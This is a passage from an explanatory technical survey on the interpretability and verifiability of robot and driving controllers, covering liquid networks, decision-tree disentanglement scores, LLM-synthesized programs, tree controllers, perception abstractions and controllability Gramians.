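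Two years later, Farsang and Grosu reported interpretable behaviour in networks that connect every neuron to every other (*Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, 2026). They again used 19 neurons for lane keeping. In their newest models, the input and the network's state also regulate the neuron's capacitance. The best of these had an average correlation between single-neuron activity and the road of 0.65 in summer and 0.77 in winter. Six of the nine models scored between 0.32 and 0.53. If one accepts this measure, interpretability doesn't require sparse wiring, although the networks were still small.

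There is reason to doubt this measure, however, because it rewards neurons for resembling the network's output. Farsang and Grosu computed the correlation between each neuron's activity and the network's own steering predictions. If all 19 neurons simply copied those predictions, the network would get a perfect score of 1, but a person looking at the neurons would learn little about how the network arrived at them. A neuron with the kind of specialised role that Hasani had pointed to in 2020, such as responding only to left turns, would score lower. Farsang and Grosu did not test whether people understood the networks any better, which Doshi-Velez and Kim would have asked for.

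Liquid networks are no longer always small. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, lists a family of liquid-inspired models with between 350 million and 8.3 billion parameters. Such models have too many neurons for anyone to plot each one's activity on a map of a test track. The reputation of liquid networks for interpretability has nevertheless spread to other fields. *Liquid Neural Networks* (2025), a paper on telecommunications, describes them as significantly more interpretable than traditional networks and suggests that this would help operators understand how a network manages radio spectrum. It bases the claim on work that used decision trees to analyse what individual neurons do.

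## Scoring a robot controller's neurons with decision trees

Hasani had judged the roles of the car's neurons by looking at plots, and another reader might have seen different roles. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) replaced this visual judgment with a quantitative procedure. To measure a policy's interpretability, the team, which worked at MIT and included Hasani, fitted a decision tree to each neuron, read the tree as a list of rules, and scored how neatly the neurons and rules matched. They titled the final version *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (2023).

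The numbers depend on a definition of interpretability that Wang and colleagues took from research on images. In that field, a representation is disentangled if each of its components tracks one factor of variation, meaning one thing that differs between pictures, such as an object's colour or shape. Wang and colleagues adapt this to control by treating a controller as interpretable to the extent that each neuron represents one strategy the robot uses in one part of its task. In a walking robot, one neuron might follow the phases of the gait while another handles recovery from a slip. This explanation-centred definition is close to Lipton's decomposability, but a computer can apply it without asking anyone whether they understand the controller.

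### From a neuron's activity to a rule

Researchers who work with images often know the factors in advance, because they generated the pictures. Nobody has a list of the strategies inside a trained controller, so the algorithm builds one from recordings:

1. Run the trained controller many times. At each step, record the true state of the world (for a car, values such as speed and distance from the lane centre) and the response of every neuron under study.
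2. For each neuron, fit a decision tree that predicts the neuron's response from the state. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing a state variable with a threshold. These trees ask at most three questions in a row, and each endpoint must cover at least a tenth of the data.
3. Follow each path from the first question to an endpoint, and join the conditions along it with "and". The result is a rule about the state.
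4. Train a classifier that takes only the neuron's response and picks the rule that should be in force. A car on the road has a camera image but no exact measurement of its distance from the lane centre, so an observer needs a way to get from neuron to rule without the state.

In the simplest task, a motor has to swing a pendulum up and hold it upright. The state is the angle θ, which is 0 when the pendulum is upright, and the angular velocity θ̇, which is positive for clockwise motion. One neuron in the neural circuit policy, the sparse worm-inspired design that had steered the Prius, received five rules:

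- θ̇ ≤ −0.33
- −0.33 < θ̇ ≤ 0.44
- θ̇ > 0.44 and θ ≤ −1.31
- θ̇ > 0.44 and −1.31 < θ ≤ 1.44
- θ̇ > 0.44 and θ > 1.44

When the pendulum swings clockwise, this neuron's response also depends on whether the pendulum is in the upper part of its swing or hanging to one side.

The rules are easy to read but often wrong about the robot's state. Wang and colleagues measured what share of the conditions in the classifier's chosen rule held in the actual state at each moment. For the pendulum, the share was 47% with the neural circuit policy and between 24% and 30% with the other networks. In the two harder tasks, it was between 48% and 62%. The 2022 version lists this accuracy among its main measures, while the 2023 version reports it in an appendix.

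### The three scores

Response variance measures how much a neuron's response varies while one rule holds. The score is the variance under each rule in a neuron's tree, averaged over rules and neurons, with each neuron's responses scaled from 0 to 1. Lower is better. A variance of 0.01 means a typical spread of a tenth of the neuron's range.

The mutual information gap measures whether one neuron stands out as the source of information about a rule. Let H[P] be the uncertainty, in bits, about whether rule P holds at a randomly chosen time step. It equals 1 bit if the rule holds half the time. Let I[z; P] be the number of bits by which knowing a neuron's response z reduces that uncertainty. The gap for rule Pₖ is:

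gap(k) = ( I[z\*; Pₖ] − maxⱼ I[zⱼ; Pₖ | Qⱼ] ) / H[Pₖ]

Here z\* is the response of the neuron that is most informative about Pₖ, and zⱼ is the response of any other neuron j. Qⱼ is the rule that neuron j is most informative about. The score is the average gap over the rules from all the neurons' trees, and a higher score is better.

The condition after the vertical bar is the correction for correlated rules. "Moving forward fast" and "moving forward slowly" are related, so a neuron devoted to one of them will carry some information about the other without mixing two jobs. The correction therefore counts only what neuron j adds for someone who already knows whether Qⱼ holds. Wang and colleagues could not compute this quantity directly, but it can be rewritten as:

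I[zⱼ; Pₖ | Qⱼ] = I[zⱼ; Pₖ] − I[Pₖ; Qⱼ] + I[Pₖ; Qⱼ | zⱼ]

The last term is never negative, so the team dropped it to get a lower bound on the runner-up's information, and set any negative result to zero. The reported gap can therefore be too large but never too small.

In an example with invented numbers, a car's controller has two neurons, A and B, and one rule is "the car is right of the lane centre", which holds half the time and so has an entropy of 1 bit. Neuron A provides 0.8 bits about this rule and neuron B provides 0.5, so without the correction the gap is (0.8 − 0.5) / 1 = 0.3. But B is most informative about a different rule, "the car points left". The two rules share 0.4 bits, since a car that is right of centre is usually steering back. The correction subtracts these 0.4 bits from B's 0.5, which leaves 0.1 and raises the gap to 0.7.

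The correction seems to fail when two neurons encode the same rule. Suppose B is an exact copy of A. It also provides 0.8 bits, and the rule it is most informative about is also "right of the lane centre". The published formula then subtracts the information that rule shares with itself, which is the full 1 bit, so B counts as zero. The gap becomes 0.8, higher than when the two neurons encoded different rules. Unless the team's code excludes this case, redundant neurons can raise a score that they should lower.

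Modularity measures how far each neuron's information is concentrated on a single rule. If K is the number of rules and P\* is the neuron's best-matching rule, the neuron's score is 1 minus a fraction. The numerator is the sum of the neuron's squared (corrected) information about each of the other K − 1 rules, and the denominator is (K − 1) · I[z; P\*]². A perfect score is 1. Squaring makes the score lenient. For example, a neuron with 0.8 bits about its best rule and 0.2 bits about every other rule gets 1 − 0.04/0.64, or about 0.94.

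### Six networks on three tasks

Wang and colleagues compared six kinds of small network: a fully connected network (FC), two gated recurrent networks (GRU and LSTM), a recurrent network based on differential equations (ODE-RNN), a closed-form version of a liquid network (CfC) and a neural circuit policy (NCP). In most of them, the layer under study had 4 neurons for the pendulum task, 10 for the running task and 8 for the driving task.

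In the running task, a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah earns reward for moving forward. In the driving task, the network uses camera images to keep a car in its lane in a simulator built on real recordings. The team trained the pendulum and running controllers five times each by reinforcement learning. It trained the driving controllers by imitation learning on about 200,000 image-and-control pairs. Bold marks the best value in each row.

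| Task and score | FC | GRU | LSTM | ODE-RNN | CfC | NCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, variance (lower is better) | 0.0242 | 0.0329 | **0.0216** | 0.0287 | 0.0272 | 0.0240 |
| Pendulum, information gap | 0.301 | 0.276 | 0.230 | 0.306 | 0.289 | **0.365** |
| Pendulum, modularity | 0.941 | 0.910 | 0.936 | 0.938 | 0.907 | **0.955** |
| Running, variance (lower is better) | 0.0187 | 0.0259 | 0.0108 | 0.0210 | 0.0234 | **0.0107** |
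| Running, information gap | 0.182 | 0.183 | 0.145 | 0.188 | 0.160 | **0.216** |
| Running, modularity | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.960 | 0.970 | 0.963 | **0.979** |
| Driving, variance (lower is better) | 0.0124 | 0.0158 | 0.0172 | 0.0151 | 0.0191 | **0.0068** |
| Driving, information gap | 0.135 | 0.161 | 0.195 | 0.159 | 0.139 | **0.390** |
| Driving, modularity | 0.970 | 0.980 | **0.985** | 0.977 | 0.968 | 0.977 |

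The neural circuit policy came first in seven of the nine rows, and the LSTM in the other two. The information gap was the only measure on which the neural circuit policy won every task. In driving, it scored twice as high as the runner-up, but the driving results don't include any measure of variation between training runs. For the pendulum, it led by 0.06, and its score had a standard deviation of 0.05 across the five runs.

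The ranking also depends somewhat on the settings used to grow the trees. The team rescored the pendulum networks under five settings, and the neural circuit policy had the largest gap in four of them. When each endpoint had to cover a fifth of the data instead of a tenth, the fully connected network led, 0.38 to 0.34.

### Checking the scores against what people find easy

To connect their scores with human understanding, as Doshi-Velez and Kim would require, Wang and colleagues relied on a study by Lage and colleagues, which found that people's response times and satisfaction are closely related to the size of an explanation and the number of new concepts in it. They measured the number of rules per neuron, the number of conditions per rule, and the number of new symbols in their trees, and checked whether networks with better disentanglement scores also had smaller explanations. In this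 table, a positive rank correlation means agreement, and each range covers the three measures.

| Score | Pendulum | Running | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response variance | −0.15 to 0.04 | 0.44 to 0.51 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Information gap | 0.43 to 0.51 | 0.42 to 0.50 | 0.66 to 0.77 |
| Modularity | −0.11 to 0.16 | 0.17 to 0.18 | 0.26 to 0.31 |

For the pendulum, variance and modularity had almost no relation to explanation size, so the information gap is the only one of the three scores with support in every task. Wang and colleagues suggest that agreement is better on harder tasks, but the evidence is weak because the driving figures compare only six networks. Two unrelated rankings of six networks would show a correlation of 0.77 or stronger, in either direction, about one time in ten.

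The bigger problem is that both sides of the comparison come from the same trees. A network whose neurons suit shallow trees may get fewer rules and a larger gap for that reason alone, even if people find it no clearer.

The team also ran a small test with ten people, who saw the car's camera image together with rules extracted from the neurons and guessed which of two steering angles the network had chosen. The wrong option was a random angle in the opposite direction. Participants were right 65% of the time for the neural circuit policy and 60% for the other networks, with standard deviations of 5 to 7 percentage points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rules help, since both figures are above the 50% expected by chance. But nobody answered without the rules for comparison, and a picture of the road is already a good clue to whether the car should steer left or right. The team calls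 the experiment minimal and says more rigorous studies are needed.

### Factors that come from the network itself

In image research, the list of true factors exists before anyone trains a network, so a network can fail by missing some of them. Here the algorithm extracts the list, a set of rules, from the same neurons it then scores. If a network does not respond to something important, such as the curvature of the road, the algorithm extracts no rules about it and the network's score does not fall. One of the eight command neurons in the driving network had a tree with no splits, so it contributed no conditions that could count against the network.

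Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these are only "pseudo-ground-truth" factors. They respond that robot learning has no real ground-truth factors to use, and that the rankings mostly stay the same when the tree settings change. That is a fair reason to try the method, but stable rankings don't show that the rules are the right ones.

People also choose the state variables that the rules may mention. For driving, these were speed, heading, two measures of position, heading error and road curvature. A neuron that responds to shadows on the road could therefore never receive a rule about shadows. If shadows fell mostly in left-hand bends, the tree might describe the neuron as a curvature neuron. The team lists this as a limitation of the method. Another limitation they list is that each rule describes a single moment, so it can't express "the car has been drifting for two seconds".

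Another concern is that the factors are correlated by construction, because two rules from the same tree can never hold at the same time. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), a study of such metrics on artificial data, found that the standard mutual information gap is sensitive to whether factors are positively or negatively correlated, particularly when there are few factors. The correction in the robot study is meant to handle correlated rules, but its bound is only approximate. The 2026 study also found that metrics of this kind need about 500 samples to be reliable, which is less of a concern here because the pendulum data alone had up to 10,000 time steps.

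### What a causal reading would need

Like Hasani's plots, mutual information shows only correlation. A neuron whose response reveals whether the car is right of the lane centre gets the same score whether or not it affects the steering.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about the inside of a network using a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Their examples are about language models, but the same distinctions apply to the driving neuron:

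| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The neuron's response reveals whether the car is right of centre (association) | Recordings of the neuron and the state |
| The neuron affects steering (intervention) | Experiments that change the neuron's response and measure what happens to the steering |
| On this particular run, the car would have left the road if the neuron had been silent (counterfactual) | A causal model that specifies what else about the run stays the same |

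If changing a neuron changes the steering, the intervention shows only that the neuron is one way to influence the car, because other neurons may do the same job. Joshi and colleagues had language models classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, with some human checking, and found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported.

The three scores are all on the association rung, but Wang and colleagues also report an intervention experiment in an appendix. After reading the rules for the driving network's eight command neurons, they suspected that three mattered little: two that mostly tracked speed, and the one whose tree had no splits. They then removed neurons one at a time. The car still covered at least 97% of its path without a crash when any one of those three was removed, but 29% or less when any one of the other five was removed.

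This is the paper's best evidence that the rules are useful, since they helped the team identify the neurons the car didn't need. It also shows a weakness in the scores, because the two speed neurons had rules and counted towards the network's disentanglement even though the car drove about as well without either of them.

Removing a neuron shows whether it matters, but not whether it does what its rule describes. To test that, one could set a "right of centre" neuron to the value it usually takes when the car is right of centre, while the car is in the middle of the lane, and see whether the car steers left. Justifying the scores would also require showing that such interventions have cleaner effects in networks with higher scores.

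*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether disentanglement scores predict if one property can be changed without affecting others in two language models. The researchers generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activity as a larger set of mostly inactive features. Most of these features tracked only one property of the sentences, so they scored well on disentanglement. But when the researchers strengthened the main feature for one property, other properties changed too. The ratio of the intended change to the sum of the unintended ones averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the autoencoder. Robot controllers with a few neurons may show fewer of these side effects, but a good correlational score doesn't prove that they do.

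Researchers can do such experiments on far larger robot controllers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) studied OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that turns images and written instructions into robot actions. They identified neurons associated with words such as "fast" and "slow", and fixed their activity at chosen values while a simulated robot carried out manipulation tasks. On average, activating the "fast" neurons made the robot's gripper move 28% further than activating the "slow" ones.

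Single neurons in large robot models often respond to several unrelated things. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a filter that removes such neurons before any intervention and keeps the ten with the clearest meaning. Many neurons in a large robot model would fail a definition of interpretability that requires one strategy per neuron.

### Disentangled controllers that crash

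None of the three formulas includes the robot's actions or the plant's equations. If someone reversed the connections between the neurons and the steering, the car would turn the wrong way, but the neurons would respond to any given sequence of images exactly as before.

In Wang and colleagues' results, the scores had little to do with performance. In the driving task, the ODE-RNN never learned to drive properly and covered only 42% of its path without a crash. Yet its information gap was higher than those of the fully connected network and the CfC, which covered 100% and 99%. In the pendulum task, the LSTM earned the best reward but had the smallest gap. The team also scored a Decision Transformer, a much larger network, on the running task. It earned a reward of about 10,000, compared with 5,823 for the neural circuit policy, but its gap was smaller, at 0.167 compared with 0.216.

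Wang and colleagues report performance separately and do not present their scores as a measure of safety, but they do suggest that individual neurons could serve as safety alarms. In the running robot's neural circuit policy, one neuron's decision tree had separate branches for a foot that touches down too early and a forward flip. A response of −0.914 or lower indicated the flip. In the next step the robot earned more reward than usual (7.1 instead of 5.4) because the flip threw its body forward, but by the fourth step it earned less (5.0 instead of 6.7).

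Correlation is enough for an alarm, so the causal objection doesn't apply here. But an engineer would need to know how many flips the alarm misses and how often it goes off during normal running, and average rewards don't measure either.

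## Controllers written as readable programs or decision trees

Wang and colleagues used decision trees to describe the neurons of a trained network. A decision tree or a short computer program can also be the controller itself. Engineers then read the same text that the machine runs, as Rudin advised. It is not yet clear whether such simple controllers perform well, or whether reading one is enough to know what the closed loop will do.

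### Programs found by a language model

In *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, Bosio and Mueller (2024) had a language model write controllers in Python. The language model takes part only in the search, which repeats four steps:

1. The software puts two high-scoring controllers into a prompt, along with a description of the task, and asks the language model for a better one. In the first round it uses starter code from an engineer.
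2. A simulator runs each new controller in closed loop with the plant.
3. A scoring function, also written by the engineer, adds up the reward.
4. The best controllers go into a database that supplies the next prompts.

Ten populations of programs evolve separately, so the search is less likely to get stuck on one idea. Each run tried around 10,000 programs and took about ten hours on one graphics card.

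One task was to swing up a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The best program amounts to two lines, where θ is the angle from upright in radians, θ̇ is its rate of change, and u is the motor command, which the simulator limits to between −1 and 1:

u = 5θ − 0.9θ̇, if |θ| < 0.5

u = sgn(θ̇), otherwise

When the pendulum is far from upright, the motor pushes as hard as it can in the direction of the swing, which adds energy. Near the top, the controller switches to a linear formula to balance the pendulum. In the published simulation, the pendulum swings up and settles.

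Language models are better at choosing a program's structure than its numbers. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds an optimiser that tunes the numbers in each candidate program before a simulator scores it. Each episode has 1,000 steps, and the program can earn at most one point per step.

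| Simulated task | Control outputs | Reward without tuning | Reward with tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 1 | 533 | 591 |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 2 | 575 | 755 |
| Two-legged "cheetah" | 6 | 159 | 252 |
| Four-legged robot | 12 | 62 | 181 |
| Unitree A1 (four-legged robot) | 12 | 34 | 153 |

A perfect score on the walking tasks would require a speed of 10 metres per second, and the Unitree A1 walked backward at about 1.5 metres per second. Every program has fewer than 35 lines, but the paper doesn't compare the programs' rewards with those of a trained network.

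The language model also wrote the comments and variable names, and these can mislead. The cheetah program begins with a note that its input is eight positions followed by nine velocities. It then stores the fourth to sixth numbers as "vel" and the seventh to ninth as "ang_vel". According to the note, five of these six "velocities" are positions. The search rewarded only speed, so it did not select for accurate names. The arithmetic describes the controller faithfully, but the names are a kind of post-hoc explanation and can be as wrong as any other.

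Programs found in this way have since become much more capable. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) compared Python controllers with neural networks on six Atari games. On three of the games, the programs beat networks trained for 20 million steps. Most of the programs needed fewer than 60,000 steps of play. In the HalfCheetah running task, a program covered 213 metres in 1,000 steps and earned a reward of 3,959, about two-thirds of what Wang and colleagues' neural circuit policy earned, though the set-ups may differ. Some of the other scores are less impressive than they look. The humanoid robot typically finished 0.44 metres behind its starting point but still earned 473 points, because the reward includes points for every step without a fall.

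The robot controllers are also harder to read than the game programs. The language model writes a list of features, such as body posture or a rhythmic timing signal, and a random search fits a matrix of weights that converts the features into motor torques. A person can understand each feature, but every torque is a weighted sum of all of them.

Other researchers limit the size or vocabulary of their programs. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limits its job-scheduling programs to a depth of four because people find large programs hard to understand, even though deeper ones can represent stronger policies. *DiPRL* (2026) uses a language with only if-else statements, and acknowledges that its readable programs may be suboptimal when the best strategy needs a loop.

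### Changing a controller and knowing the consequences

Bosio and Mueller cite Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability and add a criterion for control. They argue that people should be able to read a controller's logic and also to "modify it with a clear understanding of the consequences".

They demonstrate this with a program that moves a cup to catch a ball hanging from it by a string. The code was hard to follow at first, but they found several conditions that could never hold because the cup cannot travel that far. Watching the simulation, they noticed that the ball often hit the side of the cup. They added two lines that lower the cup's target height by 0.1 whenever the ball is more than 0.1 above the cup. Over 10,000 simulated episodes, the edited program failed much less often to catch the ball within 15 seconds.

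This is a good argument for readable code, since nobody could make such an edit by changing a few weights in a large network. But the criterion is demanding, because a reader can tell from the two new lines only that they lower the target. Whether the cup catches more balls depends on the string, the ball and the cup's motion, and Bosio and Mueller ran thousands of simulations to find out.

For the toy plant x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), an engineer could work out the consequences of an edit on paper. The controller u = −cx multiplies the state by 1 − c at each step, so raising c from 0.5 to 0.8 makes the state shrink faster, and raising it above 2 makes the state grow without limit. Few real plants are this simple. For the rest, meeting the criterion requires testing or verifying the closed loop. An engineer who retrained an unreadable network and then proved the same safety property again would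 also know one important consequence of the change.

The Atari experiments offer some evidence on how predictable edits are. After each episode, the language model received its program and a recording of the play, and revised the code. In Pong, it replaced the ball's current position with a prediction of where the ball would be five time steps later, and made the paddle follow more closely. The score rose from −8 to +18. But Ahmed and colleagues report that in 28% of the 360 episodes, the score fell by more than a quarter from the previous episode. Some of these falls may be due to luck, and a human engineer might choose edits better, but the model often made harmful changes even though it had access to readable code.

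Separating a program's structure from its constants makes some changes easier. When Ahmed and colleagues altered the physics of the game Flappy Bird, they could often restore good play by refitting only the constants. Reversing gravity, however, required a different program.

### Short formulas that never settle

Bosio and Mueller did not directly address stability, though they write that a local analysis of their pendulum controller would be trivial. With the equations as printed, the analysis gives a surprising answer. The paper's pendulum follows θ̈ = 19.6 sin θ − 0.4θ̇ + u. Near upright, sin θ is almost equal to θ, so substituting the controller gives:

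θ̈ ≈ 24.6θ − 1.3θ̇

The positive coefficient of θ means that a small lean grows, so the pendulum falls. The Python code calculates the angle with a minus sign. If this reverses the direction, the coefficient becomes 14.6, and the pendulum still falls. It balances only if the direction is reversed and one unit of motor command produces about four times the acceleration the equation implies. Since the simulated pendulum does settle, the printed equations probably leave out a conversion factor. As with the toy plant, whether a readable formula works depends on a number in the plant.

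In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023), Cyranka, Church and Lessard found more serious problems in other short controllers. They compared formulas with neural networks on a simulated pendulum task. A simulator advances time in small steps, and each step can be calculated by more than one standard method. The researchers tested what happened when they changed the method but kept the controller and the step size. Rewards are negative in this task, so values closer to zero are better.

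| Pendulum controller | Mean reward, training simulator | Mean reward, other method |
|---|---|---|
| Formula from earlier research | −150 | −703 |
| Formula found by the team | −165 | −659 |
| Network with 10 hidden neurons | −157 | −304 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |

In the training simulator, the formulas look nearly as good as the deep network. With the other method, some runs under the formula from earlier research swing back and forth forever instead of settling upright. Another formula, with a mean reward of −207, has been proved to have an endless cycle even in the training simulator.

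These cycles refute a liveness property, which a recording of a finite run cannot do. If a deterministic closed loop returns to exactly the same state, it repeats forever. Rounding errors prevent an ordinary simulation from showing that two states are exactly equal, so Cyranka and colleagues used a computer-assisted proof. They wrote one equation for each step of the cycle, with the last state leading back to the first, and found an approximate solution. Then they used intervals guaranteed to contain the true values to prove that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one.

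In a task where a moving cart swings up a pole, the team proved that a deep network also allows endless cycles, though with small oscillations. The team suggests that controllers become more robust as they gain parameters, but two simple tasks are thin evidence for that. The team also derived its own formulas by simplifying a trained network, so a better search might find better ones. Still, the results show that a controller with a short formula and a good average score can have runs that never reach the goal.

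### Trees that drive

A decision tree restricts a controller's form more than Python does. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced "interpretable continuous control trees". These trees branch on thresholds, like those that Wang and colleagues fitted, but each leaf (endpoint) contains a linear formula for the action, usually with only one or two inputs.

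One decision tree lands a simulated spacecraft. If the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0, the tree sets the main engine to 2.1 times the tilt plus 0.2, and the side engines to 9.8 times the tilt minus 0.5.

Such trees are hard to train because a yes-or-no branch has no useful gradient, the slope a learning algorithm uses to adjust a parameter in the right direction. An earlier method trained a "soft" tree, which blends all its branches, then converted it to a hard tree. In a lane-keeping task, the conversion reduced the score from 465 to −43,526. Paleja and colleagues avoid this problem by using the hard tree to choose actions throughout training and the soft tree only to calculate gradients, so the algorithm improves the performance of the same tree that engineers read.

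The table compares trees that use two inputs per leaf with the largest networks in the study.

| Task | Tree parameters | Tree score | Network parameters | Network score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 29 | 1,000 | 67,329 | 1,000 |
| Lunar lander | 101 | 258 | 68,610 | 299 |
| Lane keeping | 125 | 459 | 69,377 | 478 |
| Traffic on a one-lane ring | 125 | 122 | 77,569 | 122 |
| Traffic on a multi-lane ring | 205 | 1,280 | 83,458 | 1,012 |
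| Figure-eight road | 125 | 1,089 | 73,473 | 1,104 |

The trees do well for their size. The paper's headline claim of a 33% advantage over networks is less well supported, because it compares the tree's score on the multi-lane ring with the average of three networks, one of which had only 221 parameters. The best of the three networks scored 1,240, about 3% below the tree.

Paleja and colleagues also simulated a stretch of the I-94 highway in Michigan. Over ten test episodes, a tree with four leaves and 49 parameters made no unsafe lane changes. Another four-leaf tree was slightly easier to read, because each leaf used one input instead of two, but it made 30 unsafe lane changes.

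In a user study, 34 people calculated by hand the outputs of a decision tree, a written version of the tree's rules, and a neural network. They were faster and more accurate with the tree than with the network, and rated the tree as more interpretable. Results were about as good with the written version as with the tree. Showing people a picture of the traffic did not significantly help.

This is direct evidence that people can simulate the trees in Lipton's sense, and the studies of liquid networks have no such evidence. The result is hardly surprising, though, since calculating a network's output by hand takes many more steps. The participants also didn't have to predict where the car would go, so the study doesn't show whether they could have told the tree with 30 unsafe lane changes from the tree with none.

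### Why a tree is cheap to check

The structure that helps people understand a tree also helps a program verify it. Each leaf applies to a box of inputs, meaning a range for each input. The program can find these ranges by following the path to the leaf, since each branching point splits one range in two. Within the box, the action is a linear formula, so its largest and smallest values occur at the ends of the ranges. For example, if the spacecraft's tilt in one leaf lies between −0.1 and 0.3, a main-engine setting of 2.1 times the tilt plus 0.2 lies between −0.01 and 0.83.

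Checking all the leaves of a decision tree takes time proportional to n × d, where n is the number of branching points and d is the number of inputs. A tree with 40 branching points has only 41 leaves. In a network of piecewise-linear units, each unit can be in either of two states, so with 40 units there may be around a trillion combinations to consider.

Paleja and colleagues suggest using this check to show that a car never accelerates hard when a person is within five metres. This property is open-loop. They left safety guarantees for their driving trees to future work.

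Following a tree through the closed loop is harder. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, verified an early tree controller for balancing a pole on a cart, but relied on approximations. They asked whether software could also repair the errors that verification uncovers. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *VESPA*:

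1. Start with a box containing all the allowed starting states, and cut it along the tree's thresholds so that each piece has a single action.
2. Use the plant's equations to calculate a box that contains every state each piece could reach in one step. Repeat from the new boxes.
3. If a box includes a bad state, trace it back to the earlier states that led there.
4. Train the tree further, starting half of the practice episodes from those earlier states, and verify it again.

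The number of boxes can grow quickly. A tree with 16 leaves could cut one box into 16 pieces, and after three steps there could be 4,096. König and colleagues reduce the number by discarding any box that lies inside another with the same action, but larger trees still take more computation to verify.

In one task, a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, the method turned an unsuccessful tree into one that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every allowed starting position. For the pole on a cart, it raised the average number of provably safe steps from 64 to at least 93, short of the 200-step target. None of the original trees with nearly perfect rewards passed the 200-step check, and one passed only 27 steps. Some of these failures may be false alarms, because the boxes overestimate what the system can reach.

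A tree could also help a program verify a controller even if it were too large for a person to follow. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes rewriting a trained network as an equivalent tree before verifying the closed loop.

### Replacing the camera network in the proof

The programs and trees above take a short list of measurements as input. A car that steers by camera also needs a network to interpret the image, and nobody can formally define a lane in terms of pixels. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) kept such a network in the car but replaced it in the proof with a simple description of its errors, which they call an abstraction.

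Their network, LaneNet, estimates the car's distance from the lane centre and the angle between the car and the lane. A conventional formula converts these two estimates into a steering angle. The team divided the car's possible positions and headings into a grid and built the abstraction one cell at a time:

1. Collect at least 300 simulated camera images in the cell, and record both the true values and LaneNet's estimates.
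2. Fit a linear formula that predicts the estimates from the true values. This captures LaneNet's typical bias in that cell.
3. Calculate how far an estimate could be from the prediction before the steering would increase the car's tracking error, which combines distance and angle. Set the allowed radius just below this limit.

The abstraction then permits any estimate within the radius. The team derived the radius from the safety requirement and used the images only to set the centre. They combined the abstraction with code for the steering and the car's motion, and used CBMC, a program that verifies C code, to prove that the tracking error never increases. The proof covers a straight road, with the car within 1.2 metres of the lane's centre and 15 degrees of its direction.

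This result applies to the real network only where LaneNet's estimates stay within the allowed radius. The team measured how often they did so on new simulated images, but did not try to prove that they would. With the finest grid, more than 90% of the estimates stayed within the radius in several cells, but almost none did in others. The worst cells formed a band where the tracking error was already almost zero.

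In the toy plant, the requirement allows less estimation error the closer the state is to zero. Suppose the controller uses an estimate z of the state x, so that u = −0.5z and the next state is x − 0.5z. If x = 1, any estimate between 0 and 4 keeps the next state no further from zero than x. If x = 0.01, the estimate has to lie between 0 and 0.04.

Hsieh and colleagues consider the failure near the centre of the lane unimportant, because the car is already where it should be. That is reasonable for the centre itself, but the band where the failure occurs also includes positions where the car is off-centre and its angle cancels the distance in the formula for tracking error. The team recommends looking for a better requirement to prove in those places.

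Even with a 90% match, it is hard to judge how safe the car is, because a single estimate outside the radius may be harmless but several bad estimates in a row may be dangerous. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating the match as the probability that the car is safe, since they sampled positions evenly and a car on a real drive would not encounter them evenly.

Descriptions that match better are also harder to read. Each cell needs seven numbers, six for the linear formula and one for the radius. The coarsest grid has 40 cells and 280 numbers, while the finest has 160 cells and 1,120. An engineer can easily look up LaneNet's bias in one cell but would struggle to keep the whole description in mind.

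## Measuring neurons with tools from linear control theory

Control engineers have a standard method for deciding which parts of a large linear system matter and which they can leave out. In *From Black-Box to White-Box*, Moon (2025), a mechanical engineer, applied it to the hidden neurons of a trained network. Moon ranks the neurons to try to explain the network. This puts the method on the explanation-centred side, since it doesn't verify any safety or liveness property. Moon offers it as a starting point for others to improve.

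### Controllability and observability

A linear system with state x, input u and output y follows two equations, in which A, B and C are matrices:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

y(k) = Cx(k)

The system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. It is observable if someone who knows the inputs and outputs over a finite time can work out the starting state. Chen, in *Controllability and Observability*, gives the example of two identical masses on identical springs, with one force acting equally on both. If they start at rest they always move symmetrically, so no force can bring them to different positions, and the system is uncontrollable.

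Controllability also comes in degrees. Chen compares two controllable systems that have to move from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in two steps. One needs the inputs 1 and 1, while the other needs 100 and −99. Engineers measure such differences with two matrices called Gramians, where ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns:

W_C = BBᵀ + A(BBᵀ)Aᵀ + A²(BBᵀ)(Aᵀ)² + …

W_O = CᵀC + Aᵀ(CᵀC)A + (Aᵀ)²(CᵀC)A² + …

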